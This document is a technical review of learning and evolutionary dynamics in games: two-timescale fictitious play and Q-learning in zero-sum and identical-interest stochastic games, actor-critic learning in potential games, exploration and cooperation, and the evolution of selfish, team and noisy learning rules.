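Slowly evolving preferences and slowly learned values both determine which game players are currently playing. Sandholm's players add a bias to fitness, and players in a stochastic game add the discounted value of the next state to the immediate reward. Suppose A pays 0.5 now and B pays 0.6. A player with a bias of 0.2 toward A chooses A. So does a player with a discount factor of 0.5 who thinks that A leads to a state worth 0.4 and B to a state worth nothing. Over a short period, nobody could tell the two players apart by their choices, and the same best-response dynamic describes both.

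The preferences in Ely and Yilankaya's model resemble Q-functions even more closely than biases do. A bias depends only on a person's own action, but Ely and Yilankaya's players can have any preferences over combinations of actions. Sandholm notes that these preferences need not be connected to fitness. The Q-function for one state also ranks combinations of actions, so as long as it doesn't change, it is a preference in Ely and Yilankaya's sense.

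In the Q-learning rule, the counterpart of a slowly evolving preference is the full Q-function, which also changes slowly. Players choose by their local Q-functions, which change fast, but these are expected payoffs and so depend on what the opponent is doing. Similarly, someone who enjoys playing Hawk expects a lower payoff from it as Hawks become more common, even though her taste for it stays the same.

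DiGiovanni and colleagues object to assuming equilibrium. Their objection applies to the literature that the learning papers cite, but not to the two learning rules, because the rules' designers specify how players learn and prove that play settles.

### Selection and correction

Preferences evolve according to fitness, a standard outside the preferences, whereas a learner judges her value estimate by her own rewards and her own estimates of later states.

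Selection acts only on what people do, so a mild and a strong liking for A are equally favoured if both lead to A. But the size of a value update depends on the size of the error. With β = 0.01 and a correct target, an estimate that is 1 too high falls by 0.01, and one that is 0.1 too high falls by 0.001.

A learner also corrects errors that make no difference to her choices. If every entry of her Q-function is 10 too high, she acts as she would with the correct values and earns the same rewards. Selection among players with different fixed Q-functions would never remove this error, but her own updates gradually do.

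One argument for the comparison is that the two processes lead to similar behaviour. By Ely and Yilankaya's theorem, selection among hidden preferences leads to a Nash equilibrium of the fitness game, and the learners reach an equilibrium of the same game if fitness is a player's discounted reward. But the learners converge because Shapley's value iteration is a contraction, and selection has no such guarantee of convergence.

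### A population and a single player

In Sandholm's model, no individual's preferences have to change, and a population can split between two actions because its members have different preferences. A learner has only one table of values for each state and must revise it herself.

Mohlin and Rigos (2024), in *Preferences as Heuristics*, narrow this gap by modelling how one individual's preference adapts to her social environment. Their decision maker cannot always tell which of two actions is better, but she can develop a liking for one of them. A stronger liking makes her less likely to miss that action when it is better and more likely to take it when it is worse. Suppose the action is better on 90 occasions out of 100, and without any liking she chooses wrongly a fifth of the time, whether or not it is better. She then misses it 18 times when it is better and takes it twice when it is worse.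 If a mild liking halves the first error rate and doubles the second, she makes 9 + 4 = 13 mistakes instead of 20.

Like a value estimate, a preference of this kind belongs to one person and responds to her surroundings. But the preference is useful because it distorts her comparison of the two actions in a helpful direction, whereas a value estimate is supposed to become correct.

### Why a learner would go slowly

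A population's tastes change slowly because of turnover, but a learner's memory has no turnover. In fictitious play with known rewards and transition probabilities, the learner can calculate the exact target for each entry of her Q-function and could adopt it at once, but the rule moves each entry only a small part of the way towards its target.

Randomness also does not explain why one step size shrinks faster than the other. If rewards and transitions are random, a player who does not know them has reason to average many observations. But her opponent's actions can be random too, and each visit to a state gives her one observation of the opponent and one of what follows, so randomness is a reason to shrink both step sizes.

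Sayin and colleagues give a better, technical explanation based on how a player can interpret the evidence from her own rewards. It would apply even if human tastes changed overnight.

A defender could also say that the size of the gap matters less than the theory suggests. Sandholm still finds rapid change in coordination games after limiting the speed of behaviour, and the estimates in the Q-learning experiments converged even though the two step sizes were close. These results suggest that the models can work with a modest gap, but they are not evidence about which of the two changes faster in people.

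### One value for each zero-sum game

The slow update needs only one number from each later state, the state's worth to the player. A zero-sum game always provides this number because all of its equilibria give a player the same payoff, called the value of the game. If no payoff in the game changes by more than 0.01, the value changes by at most 0.01. Slow changes in the Q-function therefore cause only slow changes in the values used to update it.

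Behaviour itself can still jump. Suppose player 1 gets 0 from A and e from B, whatever player 2 does. As e rises from −0.01 to 0.01, player 1's best choice switches from A to B, but the value of the game rises only from 0 to 0.01. Tikhonov's theorem would require the resting point of behaviour to move continuously, and here it does not. The learning proof still works because Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar need to show only that each player's estimate follows the value of the current auxiliary game, not that the player's strategy changes smoothly.

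### Two equilibria and the effect of history

Now suppose the players have a common interest. Each gets q if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. As long as q is positive, either match is an equilibrium. A player prefers A if she thinks the other will choose it with probability above 1/(1 + q), which is about 56% when q = 0.8.

If both players start out believing that the other chooses A 60% of the time, they match on A in every round, and each learns that the state is worth 0.8. If they start at 50%, they match on B, and each learns that the state is worth 1. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so a slow equation that takes only payoffs as input cannot determine which value the players learn. Ozdaglar and colleagues give this lack of a unique value as one reason Shapley's value iteration has no counterpart for games in general.

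The effect can spread to other states. Suppose that in an earlier state the players can take a certain payoff of 0.8 or move on to this game, and that their discount factor is 0.9. Moving on is worth 0.9 if they match on B but only 0.72 if they match on A, so the best choice in the earlier state depends on what the players happened to believe when they first reached the later one.

The payoff q may also change slowly, for example because a match on A leads to another state that the players are still learning to value. The table follows two pairs of players as q falls from 1.5 to −0.1 and then recovers. The last column gives player 1's value in a zero-sum game with the same payoffs to her.

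| q | Pair that starts by matching on A | Pair that starts by matching on B | Zero-sum version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| −0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 again | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

The first pair keeps matching on A until q is almost zero, because neither player can gain by switching alone. When q falls below zero, that equilibrium disappears. Both players move to B, and the value of the state jumps from about 0 to 1. They stay on B when q recovers, although they would now earn more by matching on A. In the zero-sum version, the value changes gradually and returns to where it began.

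Jumps in Sandholm's coordination games have the same cause. Sandholm attributes them to how equilibria respond to preferences. An equilibration game has only one equilibrium, which moves continuously as preferences change, but in a coordination game an arbitrarily small change in preferences can remove an equilibrium and leave no other nearby.

The slow quantity changes gradually in both settings. The distribution of biases changes continuously while behaviour jumps, and a learner's estimates for earlier states still move in small steps when the target they move toward jumps.

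Sandholm's model, which the learning papers cite for slow preferences, therefore also shows why slow values might not be enough outside zero-sum games. Separating the speeds gives play time to reach an equilibrium but does not determine which one. In Sandholm's model, that depends on history, because the population stays at its current equilibrium for as long as that equilibrium is stable. A proof for learners with common interests would have to track history in a similar way, or show that the estimates converge whichever equilibrium the players reach. In their review, Ozdaglar and colleagues listed the convergence of their rules in such games as an open problem.

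## 2021 to 2026: equal speeds, reversed speeds and other kinds of game

Baudin and Laraki proved that learning can converge in identical-interest stochastic games, in which every player receives the same reward, even when there are several equilibria. Their players know the rewards and transition probabilities and see one another's actions. In each state, a player chooses a best response to the others' average past behaviour there. She estimates the state's value as a weighted average of its auxiliary payoffs so far. The proof shows that these estimates converge whichever equilibrium the players reach.

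The weights determine how fast the estimates change relative to the beliefs. If later payoffs count for less and less, the estimates become slower than the beliefs, as in the dynamic of Leslie and colleagues. If all payoffs count equally, the estimates are plain averages, like the beliefs, and neither become slow relative to the other. In both cases, play converges with probability 1 to the set of stationary equilibria, in which strategies depend only on the current state. The proof assumes that, after some fixed number of rounds, the game could be in any state, whatever the players do.

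### Why common interests remove the need for slow values

When players share a payoff, anyone who moves toward a best response raises it for everybody. The auxiliary payoff in a state can therefore fall only if the estimates for later states fall, and discounting passes on at most a fraction δ of that fall. Let g be the auxiliary payoff minus the estimate, in the state where this difference is smallest. In continuous time, with estimates moving at rate α, a negative g follows

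g′ ≥ −α(1 − δ)g

so any overestimate dies away. The total amount by which an estimate can fall is at most the largest initial overestimate divided by 1 − δ. If δ = 0.9 and the largest overestimate is 0.1, no estimate can fall by more than 1 in total. The estimates also cannot rise without limit, because rewards are bounded, so they must converge.

The rate α does not appear in that limit, so Baudin and Laraki's continuous-time theorem sets no upper bound on the speed of the estimates. It requires only that their rate never increases and that its integral over time is infinite.

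The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. In the example where a match on A yields 0.8 and a match on B yields 1, they may still learn to match on A. Baudin and Laraki also prove convergence when players start with different estimates, or when their rewards differ by a constant. They leave open whether the rule of Sayin and colleagues converges in these games. Under that rule, players update their values separately, so their auxiliary payoffs can differ even when their rewards are identical.

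### A constant ratio in zero-sum games

Baudin and Laraki's result for zero-sum games is weaker. If the speed of the estimates relative to the strategies levels off instead of falling to zero, the result guarantees only an approximate equilibrium, with an error proportional to that speed. This error arises because every change in the estimates can increase w, the players' total possible gain from switching.

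The inequalities in the proof of Leslie and colleagues allow a stronger conclusion, because the estimates change less as they approach the true values. Let W be the largest w in any state, and let D again be the largest gap between an estimate and the value of its auxiliary game. If the estimates move at a constant rate α, then

W′ ≤ −W + 2δα(D + W)

D′ ≤ −α(1 − δ)D + α(1 + δ)W

The second inequality eventually keeps D below about (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) times W. Substituting this bound into the first inequality shows that D and W both go to zero if α is below (1 − δ)/(4δ). This limit is 0.25 when δ = 0.5, about 0.028 when δ = 0.9, and about 0.0025 when δ = 0.99. The argument covers the continuous-time dynamic with shared estimates, and a larger ratio α might work too. In that setting, values can stay slower by a constant factor and still converge exactly.

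A constant ratio also avoids the 1/t rate, which is extremely slow. With one action, δ = 0.9 and α = 0.02, the error halves about every 350 units of time.

### Players who choose their own step sizes

So far, both players have used the same step sizes. Competitors have no reason to agree on step sizes, and people seem to use different ones. *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Arslantas, Yuceel and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1997 experiment by Yin-Wong Cheung and Daniel Friedman in which people differed considerably in how much weight they gave to recent observations.

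Sayin and Cetiner (2022), in *On the Heterogeneity of Independent Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, analysed the two-speed fictitious play of Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar with different step sizes for each player. The players still see each other's actions and know the rewards and transition probabilities. Let d_α be the long-run ratio of the smaller belief step to the larger one, and d_β the same ratio for the Q-functions. Play converges to an equilibrium with probability 1 if every state keeps recurring and

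γ < d_α × d_β

where γ is the discount factor, now for payoffs that are not rescaled. (The theorem also includes the case where the two sides are equal, but the proof requires a strict inequality.)

In their numerical example, d_α is 0.9 and d_β is 0.95. The product is 0.855, so the theorem covers their discount factor of 0.8 but would not cover 0.9. The estimates converged in the example. In a repeated game with one state and no weight on the future, any fixed ratio between the players' speeds works.

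The limit on γ arises because the players' rewards no longer cancel when they update their Q-functions at different rates. At equal rates, adding the two updates removes the rewards. When one player is slower, her Q-function reflects less of the same reward at any given time, so part of it remains in the sum. Sayin and Cetiner show that in the long run neither player underestimates her Q-function, because what she expects from her best response is never less than the value of her auxiliary game. The two players' errors are then both positive or zero, so they cannot offset each other. Sayin and Cetiner then add d_β times the faster player's error to the slower player's error. The rewards cancel in this weighted sum, which shrinks to zero when γ is below the limit.

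Arslantas and colleagues allow greater differences between players. One player may see all of the opponent's actions while the other sees only some or none. A player may know the game or learn from rewards alone, and may choose exact or noisy best responses. The players' value steps need not be comparable, but each player must still update her state values more slowly than her estimates of what her own actions are worth.

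In exchange, the discount factor γ must be below d/2, where d is the ratio of the players' fast step sizes. The 2 arises because, without comparable value steps, the proof can't use the weighted sum and instead allows for both players' errors being largest at the same time. Even players with identical fast steps (d = 1) therefore need γ below 0.5. Sayin and Cetiner mention that γ can be interpreted as the probability that the game continues after each round, in which case such a game lasts fewer than two rounds on average. Noisy choices also affect the error bound much more as γ approaches d/2. With d = 1, the bound multiplies the noise by 6.1 at γ = 0.3 and by 148 at γ = 0.49.

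Arslantas and colleagues simulated three pairs of players in a game with two states and two actions, running each pair 30 times with γ = 0.3. All the value estimates ended up within the theoretical bounds. Convergence was faster when the less informed player saw half of the opponent's actions than when that player saw none.

In the simulation with different learning rates, the fast step sizes fall as k^−0.96 and the slow ones as 1/k, where k counts updates. After a million updates, the slow step is still more than half the size of the fast one, so the simulation is closer to a test of equal speeds, with players who care little about the future. Both limits on the discount factor come from worst-case bounds, and neither paper shows that learning fails beyond them.

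### What a finite run needs

A ratio that tends to zero guarantees nothing about any particular round. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, replace it with a constant ratio and two nested loops. Each player sees only the state and her own rewards, and keeps three quantities:

1. Her action values q(s, a) estimate what each action is worth against the opponent's current play. They change with step size α.
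2. Her policy, the probability of each action in each state, moves toward a softmax response to q. Its step size is cα, where c is a constant below 1.
3. Her state values stay fixed for K rounds. She then sets each one to the average of q under her policy, and starts another K rounds.

The state values change most slowly, as in the rule of Sayin and colleagues, but here they stay fixed during each inner loop, so the players face the same auxiliary games throughout the loop. The action values change fastest. Whether values must change more slowly than strategies therefore depends on the kind of value. A player needs up-to-date information about her current actions, but in a zero-sum game she also benefits from keeping the values of later states fixed while she learns.

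For a game with one state and rewards between −1 and 1, Chen and colleagues bound the players' expected total gain from switching after K rounds by

3(1 − cα/2)^K + Cα/c + 2τ ln A

where A is the larger number of actions, C depends only on A, and τ is the temperature of the softmax. The first term is the remaining effect of the starting point, the second comes from random rewards and actions, and the third from the players' noisy choices. Halving α halves the second term, but the first then takes about twice as many rounds to shrink by the same factor. No number of rounds reduces the third term, which is 0.11 with three actions and τ = 0.05.

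If α falls in proportion to 1/k, the first two terms together fall as 1/K, so players need a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε to bring them below a target ε. In games with several states, the number of rounds grows roughly as 1/ε², because the players' separate state values can again make the auxiliary games depart from zero-sum. The state values also take time to become correct. With γ = 0.9, the part of the bound that reflects this delay eventually shrinks by about 5% with each outer loop.

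The ratio c does not depend on the length of the run, but it must be small enough for the game. In games with several states, its upper limit is proportional to (1 − γ)², so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the limit 100 times smaller. Reducing the noise in players' choices also lowers the limit. The error from noisy choices grows as 1/(1 − γ)², so the bound becomes very loose for patient players unless they choose almost without noise, and then their policies must change very slowly.

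These bounds apply to the policy at the end of the run (the last iterate), whereas the guarantee for the 2021 Q-learning rule covers weighted averages of past strategies, which can settle while the strategies being played keep changing. *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2024) continues this line of work and also proves a last-iterate result.

### Fast values and slow policies

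Many learning algorithms use an actor-critic design, in which the actor is the policy and the critic estimates how good each action is under that policy. The algorithm uses these estimates to change the policy so that better actions become more likely. Each change makes the estimates out of date, because an action's value depends on what the learner will do later and on what the other players are doing. Designers therefore usually make the critic learn faster than the actor, so that each policy change uses accurate estimates.

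Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games*, use this order for several players. In a Markov potential game, when one player changes her policy, her total discounted payoff changes by the same amount as a potential function shared by all players. The simplest case is an identical-interest game, where the potential is the common payoff. Each player sees only the state and her own reward, and need not know that other players exist.

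In their rule, the fast Q-estimate includes future rewards. After a reward r and a move to state s′, its target is r plus the discounted average of the current estimates in s′, so the rule has no separate, slowly changing state value. The policy moves slowly toward the action with the highest estimate, and each player sometimes chooses an action at random. Every player's policy step must become negligible relative to every player's Q-step. Players may use different step sizes, as long as their policy steps stay within a constant factor of one another and their Q-steps do too.

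Maheshwari and colleagues prove that the Q-estimates track the true values of the current policies, and that the policies converge to the set of Nash equilibria with probability 1. They assume that, under some combination of actions, the game would keep returning to every state without following a fixed cycle. The proof gives no rate of convergence. They point out that their order of speeds is the reverse of the one in the 2021 Q-learning paper.

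Once the estimates are accurate, every policy change that benefits a player raises the potential, which keeps rising until no player can gain by switching. The proof therefore does not need a unique value for each state or Shapley's contraction, but it requires policies to change gradually. Suppose two players earn 1 for a match, and one plays A while the other plays B. If both jump to their best responses, they keep swapping actions and never match. If both move gradually, their expected payoff rises from 0 to 1/2 as each approaches an even mixture, and any small imbalance can then lead them to a match.

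Convergence proofs for identical-interest games therefore cover values that update more slowly than strategies, at the same speed, or faster, although the learning rules also differ in other ways. The table compares the speed orderings and what each proof relies on.

| Rule | Games | Fastest to slowest | What drives convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baudin and Laraki | Identical interest | Equal speeds allowed | Estimates can fall only a limited amount |
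| Chen and colleagues | Two-player zero-sum | Action values, policies, state values | Shapley's contraction |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | Markov potential | Q-estimates, policies | The potential rises |

*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) gives a finite-run bound for players who see only part of the state. If the Q-estimates for every policy in the run are accurate to within a fixed error, at least one of the K policies is close to equilibrium after K updates. One part of the bound falls roughly as (log K)/√K, another is proportional to the error in the Q-estimates, and a third grows as √K because the game that the players learn from is only approximately a potential game. Extra updates therefore tighten the bound only up to a point. This approach relies on a sufficiently accurate critic at each update instead of a ratio that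 tends to zero.

General games have neither a shared potential nor a unique value for each state. Maheshwari and colleagues recount that Borkar's 2002 actor-critic algorithm leads to a weaker kind of equilibrium in such games, which may not be a Nash equilibrium. Prasad and colleagues proposed another algorithm in 2015, but it requires players to know their opponents' rewards.

### When a fast critic is not enough

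*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies actor-critic learners that also get a bonus for keeping their choices random. In its simulations of a matching game, the critic's step size is 0.01 and the actor's is 10^−7, a ratio of 100,000 to one. Without the bonus, if one of two actions is always better by 1, the odds of choosing it rise by a factor of about 2.7 every 10 million rounds.

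With the critic this fast, the analysis can use the true values of the current policies. Let z be the logarithm of an action's probability divided by that of a reference action, and let Δ be the difference between the two actions' values. With time rescaled,

z′ = Δ − ηz

where η is the strength of exploration. Geng and colleagues call z a preference, although it describes the policy itself. The slow quantity in their model is therefore behaviour, which is the fast quantity in Sandholm's.

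They prove that learning without exploration preserves the weighted volume of any region of starting policies, though it may stretch the region in some directions and squeeze it in others. The region therefore cannot shrink to a point, so no equilibrium in which players use every action can attract all the policies near it. This holds for any rewards, even if the critic is perfectly accurate.

The matching game has two states. Player 1 wins 1 for a match in one state, and player 2 wins 1 for a match in the other. The state changes whenever player 1 chooses heads. Without exploration, the policies follow closed cycles when the discount factor γ is 0 and more complicated paths when it is 0.5. When γ is 0.95, learning is chaotic, and changing each starting probability by 0.001 eventually leads to a very different path. The simulated learners stayed close to the theoretical path at the two lower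 discount factors. At 0.95 they eventually left it, so the approximation could not predict their long-run path even with a very large difference in speed.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of fast values, because these learners follow the replicator dynamic, which also cycles in zero-sum games with a single state. However, the chaos appeared only when players cared about the future, which links their choices in the two states. Ozdaglar and colleagues explain that slow state values weaken this link.

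A little exploration stabilises the game. With η = 0.1, Geng and colleagues found that small differences between paths died away at every discount factor they examined. At γ = 0.95, ten random starting points all led to equal use of heads and tails. The term −ηz makes old preferences fade, so an action stays popular only if it remains better. An equilibrium is stable when η is greater than the fastest rate at which small deviations from it would grow without this term.

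### Exploration and cooperation

Geng and colleagues also apply the model to a prisoner's dilemma in which defection damages the environment. In the good state, a cooperator gives up 1 so that the other player gains 5. Any defection leads to a bad state in which nobody earns anything, and each round there has a 5% chance of restoring the good state.

If γ = 0.9 and the partner always cooperates, cooperating forever is worth 40, while defecting once and then returning to cooperation is worth about 16. If the partner always defects, cooperating costs 1 and cannot prevent the damage. The environment therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game with two stable outcomes. Without exploration, two players who start with the same probability of cooperating end up cooperating only if that probability is above about 48%.

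Solving the model's equilibrium equation gives these stable rates of cooperation in the good state:

| Exploration η | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% and nearly 100% | 13% and nearly 100% |
| 1.5 | nearly 100% | 39% |
| 3 | 52% and nearly 100% | 45% |
| 5.5 | 51% | 48% |

At γ = 0.9, the level of cooperation at the less cooperative equilibrium rises with η. It reaches 40% at about η = 0.89, where this equilibrium meets an unstable one and disappears. Stable equilibria vanish in the same way in Sandholm's coordination games, where behaviour jumps because it is fast. Here policies are slow, so the players move gradually to nearly full cooperation. Geng and colleagues found that only about half of the possible starting policies lead to cooperation at η = 0.5, but all those that use both actions do at η = 1.5. Stronger exploration undermines cooperation by pulling the players back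 toward random choice.

At γ = 0.5, exploration removes the cooperative equilibrium instead, once η exceeds about 0.74. Exploration pulls both players towards choosing at random, so which equilibrium it removes depends on which action is better when they both do so. Cooperation is then better by about 0.1 at γ = 0.9, and defection by about 0.44 at γ = 0.5.

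## From 2006: evolving what learners aim at, when learning is unfinished

Geng and colleagues chose how strongly their learners explore. If learners with different levels of exploration or different aims competed in one population, selection would determine which became common, and the result might depend on how much they had learned before selection acted. Most models of evolving preferences leave this question out because they assume that behaviour has already settled. In other studies, selection acts on players who have met only a few partners, are still learning, or never stop making mistakes.

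### Too few games between births

The replicator equation assigns each action its average payoff against the whole population. This is accurate only if everyone plays many times before anyone reproduces. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2006), in *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics*, varied the number of games between births. In their model, individuals inherit an action and never learn. First, s randomly chosen pairs play a game. One individual then reproduces, with probability proportional to its payoff from these games, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. All payoffs then reset to zero and the cycle repeats.

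In one of their games, the payoffs to the player choosing the row are:

| | against 1 | against 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Action 2 | 0.75 | 0.01 |

Action 1 is better whatever the partner does, so it always takes over under the replicator equation, but with s = 1 action 2 usually wins. Only one pair plays, so nobody else earns anything. If both players choose action 1, it is certain to reproduce. The same is true of action 2, although its players earn only 0.01 each. The size of the payoffs therefore matters only when the two players choose different actions, and then action 2 earns 0.75 and action 1 earns 0.25.

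Suppose 90% of a large population play action 1. If everyone plays many times between births, players of action 1 produce 92.5% of the offspring and their share rises. If only one pair plays between births, the figure is 85.5% and their share falls. In this one-pair case, action 1 takes over a population of 100 only about 1.5% of the time, even when 90 play it at the start.

Roca and colleagues found that in a population of 100, about 10 games per birth are enough to restore the usual result in this game. It takes about 100 in a stag hunt, a coordination game in which action 1 pays more if both players choose it but action 2 is safer. With many games per birth, action 1 wins if it starts with more than about 49% of the population. Fewer games raise that threshold, and with one game per birth the population moves toward action 2 from any mixture. In a snowdrift game, which has the same structure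 as Hawk-Dove, the population stays near its mixed equilibrium for a long time with 100 games per birth but drifts toward a single action with 5.

An individual in this population survives for 100 births on average. It plays about two games in its life when s = 1, about 20 when s = 10, and about 200 when s = 100. No behaviour has to settle here, but slow selection is still useful because it averages out the luck of who met whom, and how slow it must be depends on the game.

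### Selfish learners and team learners

In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, Alex McAvoy and colleagues studied selection among players who are still learning. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. A strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. At each learning step, a player considers a small random change to one of these probabilities and adopts it if it serves her objective.

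A selfish learner's objective is her own payoff. The alternative is *fairness-mediated team learning*, or team learning for short. A team learner sometimes tries to raise the two players' total payoff and sometimes tries to reduce the difference between their payoffs. If the difference is d, she aims for the higher total with probability

e^(−d²/(2σ²))

where σ is her tolerance for inequality. With σ = 0.1, she always aims for a higher total when payoffs are equal. She does so 61% of the time when they differ by 0.1, and only 1% of the time when they differ by 0.3.

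The main example is a donation game, in which a cooperator gives up 1 so that the other player gains 2. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. Two selfish learners who started with random strategies ended up cooperating in only about 6% of simulations, and nearly all the rest ended in mutual defection. When one of the two was a team learner, more than 99% of simulations reached the efficient outcome.

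Suppose both players begin by always defecting. Their payoffs are equal and low, so the team learner accepts changes that make her cooperate occasionally. The partner exploits this, and a gap opens between their payoffs. The team learner then looks for changes that narrow the gap, and makes her cooperation more conditional on the partner's behaviour. In the simplest case, she cooperates with probability p if the partner has just cooperated and q if the partner has just defected. Cooperating lowers the partner's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 2(p − q) in the next round, so a selfish partner gains by cooperating more once p − q exceeds one half.

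Both objectives are necessary. A player who cares only about the total payoff tends to cooperate unconditionally, and a selfish partner exploits her. A player who cares only about fairness often ends up with equal but low payoffs. Combining fairness with selfishness does little better than selfishness alone.

McAvoy and colleagues repeated the comparison in other games. The table lists the payoffs for mutual cooperation, a lone cooperator, a lone defector and mutual defection, in that order, along with the percentage of simulations that reached an approximately efficient outcome.

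| Game | Payoffs | Two selfish learners | One team learner, one selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 1, −1, 2, 0 | 6% | over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, best to take turns | 3, −1, 9, 0 | 5% | over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, worst to take turns | 4, 0, 5, 3 | 3% | 20% |
| Stag hunt | 5, 1, 4, 2 | 63% | 90% |
| Stag hunt, worst to take turns | 4, 0, 3, 2 | 38% | 60% |
| Snowdrift | 3, 0, 4, −1 | 25% | 98% |
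| Snowdrift, best to take turns | 3, 0, 9, −1 | over 99% | over 99% |
| Hero game | 1, 3, 2, 0 | over 99% | over 99% |

In the hero game, the players do best if one cooperates and the other defects, but each would rather be the cooperator. Two selfish learners play efficiently but unfairly, with one usually keeping the better role. A selfish learner and a team learner take turns in it.

Team learning does worst where taking turns is worse than mutual defection. From mutual defection, a team learner cannot raise the total by cooperating alone, so she has no reason to start. She improves the average only because random starting strategies sometimes lead to cooperation before the players get stuck.

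### How the length of learning changes the winner

McAvoy and colleagues let the learning rules evolve. They calculated what each rule earns against every other rule after n learning steps and entered these payoffs into the replicator equation. When n is small, selection acts on learners who have hardly begun, but as n grows, their behaviour has nearly settled by the time selection acts.

In the donation game, selfish learning takes over if n, the number of learning steps, is below about 20, because a team learner makes sacrifices early on, before her partner has had time to respond. With slightly more steps, whichever rule is already common enough wins. When n is above about 60, team learning spreads from any starting share.

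Even then, a selfish learner earns at least as much as the team learner she is paired with. But at the end of learning, two selfish learners average only about 0.06 each in the donation game, while a team learner paired with a selfish one earns nearly 1. A rare team learner in a population of selfish learners therefore earns much more than the average.

In the other games too, selfish learning always wins when n is very small. Team learning wins for large n in every game in the table except the last two, where the rules end up almost equally fit. Selfish learners already reach the highest average payoff in those two games, and how evenly they share it doesn't enter the replicator equation.

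Learning takes far more than 60 steps to finish. The simulations end only when neither player has accepted a change for 10,000 steps. In the donation game, assuming complete separation would still predict the correct winner for any horizon above about 60 steps, even when learning is unfinished, but would be wrong for horizons below about 20.

The thresholds depend on the model's measure of fitness, which is the payoff players are earning after n steps and excludes what they earned before then. If fitness were the average over the whole learning period, the team learner's early losses would count against her for longer, and she would probably need more than 60 steps. The model also holds the shares of the two rules fixed until every pair has completed n steps, whereas in Sandholm's model with a speed limit, selection continues while behaviour is catching up.

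McAvoy and colleagues also chose a σ for each game, usually the one that gave the team learner the highest payoff against a selfish partner. They report similar results with σ = 0.25 throughout. The competition shows that selfish learning is vulnerable, but it involves only two rules, so team learning might not resist every other rule.

They looked for signs of these objectives in an earlier experiment, in which people played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma without knowing that their opponent was a computer. One program was extortionate, so the computer gained three times as much as the person from any move away from mutual defection. Another was generous, so the computer bore most of the loss when play fell short of full cooperation. A person could earn the most against either program by always cooperating, and the monetary incentive to cooperate more was the same, so selfish learners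 should behave alike in both cases.

They did not. Participants at first cooperated 31% of the time with each program. By the last three rounds, they were cooperating 85% of the time with the generous program but only 33% with the extortionate one. The two treatments had only 28 participants in total, but the large difference suggests that people care about fairness while they learn. It doesn't show that selection on slow learners produced this concern, because people could have brought norms of fairness from elsewhere.

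### When the noisier learner gains

Learning can also remain unfinished no matter how long it lasts. If players sometimes switch to a worse action, their behaviour never stops changing, although the long-run frequency of each outcome settles. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, let the amount of this noise evolve.

From time to time, a player compares her current action with the alternative. If switching would raise her payoff by g, she switches with probability

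1/(1 + e^(−βg))

where β is her sensitivity to payoffs. This is the noisy choice from Mukherjee and Roy's model, with β in place of 1/η, so a higher β means less noise. Fitness is a player's average payoff over an unlimited number of rounds, so selection waits for these averages to settle. The model therefore keeps complete separation, but drops the assumption that separation brings players to an equilibrium.

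In most prisoner's dilemmas, selection favours higher sensitivity. If players in the donation game choose only between cooperating and defecting, a player with sensitivity β cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^β). A more sensitive player defects more often and so earns more, whatever the partner does. As everybody becomes more sensitive, the average payoff falls from 0.5 at β = 0 to 0.12 at β = 2 and 0.007 at β = 5.

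Snowdrift games can be different. In one example, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator earns 0.1 and the defector 1.5. There are two equilibria, each with one cooperator and one defector, and both players would rather defect. Solving the model for two levels of sensitivity gives these average payoffs to the player choosing the row:

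| | against β = 2 | against β = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| β = 16 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

A player therefore does slightly better when her sensitivity is the opposite of her partner's. When a noisy player meets a sensitive one, the noisy player earns 0.74 and the sensitive one earns 0.63.

The noisy player gains because she is more likely to leave her worse equilibrium by mistake than her better one. In the worse one she is the lone cooperator, and switching to defection lowers her payoff by only 0.1, so she switches 45% of the times she reconsiders. Both players are then defecting, and the sensitive partner is likely to give way by cooperating. In the better one the noisy player is the lone defector, and switching would lower her payoff by 0.5, so she switches only 27% of the time.

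In this game, sensitivity rises from zero and settles at 5.58, where players are in one of the two equilibria about 76% of the time. Couto and colleagues found two ranges of snowdrift games in which sensitivity settles at a finite value. In both ranges, a player loses less from a mistake in the equilibrium she likes less. In the snowdrift games between these ranges, she loses less from a mistake in the equilibrium she prefers, and sensitivity increases without limit.

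Some stag hunts produce a split population. In the paper's example, sensitivity first approaches 3.01. Selection then favours both higher and lower values, so one group chooses almost at random while the other responds accurately to its partner. Two accurate players usually settle on the safe but less rewarding action. A partner who chooses almost at random sometimes cooperates, and an accurate player then follows, so the pair reaches the better outcome. This split occurs only if defection is the safer action.

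Couto and colleagues compare these results with the red king effect in biology, in which the slower-evolving of two cooperating species can end up with the larger benefit. Unlike the slower-evolving species, the noisy player reconsiders as often as her partner, and in the bad equilibrium she switches more often. In both cases, the more responsive side accommodates the other.

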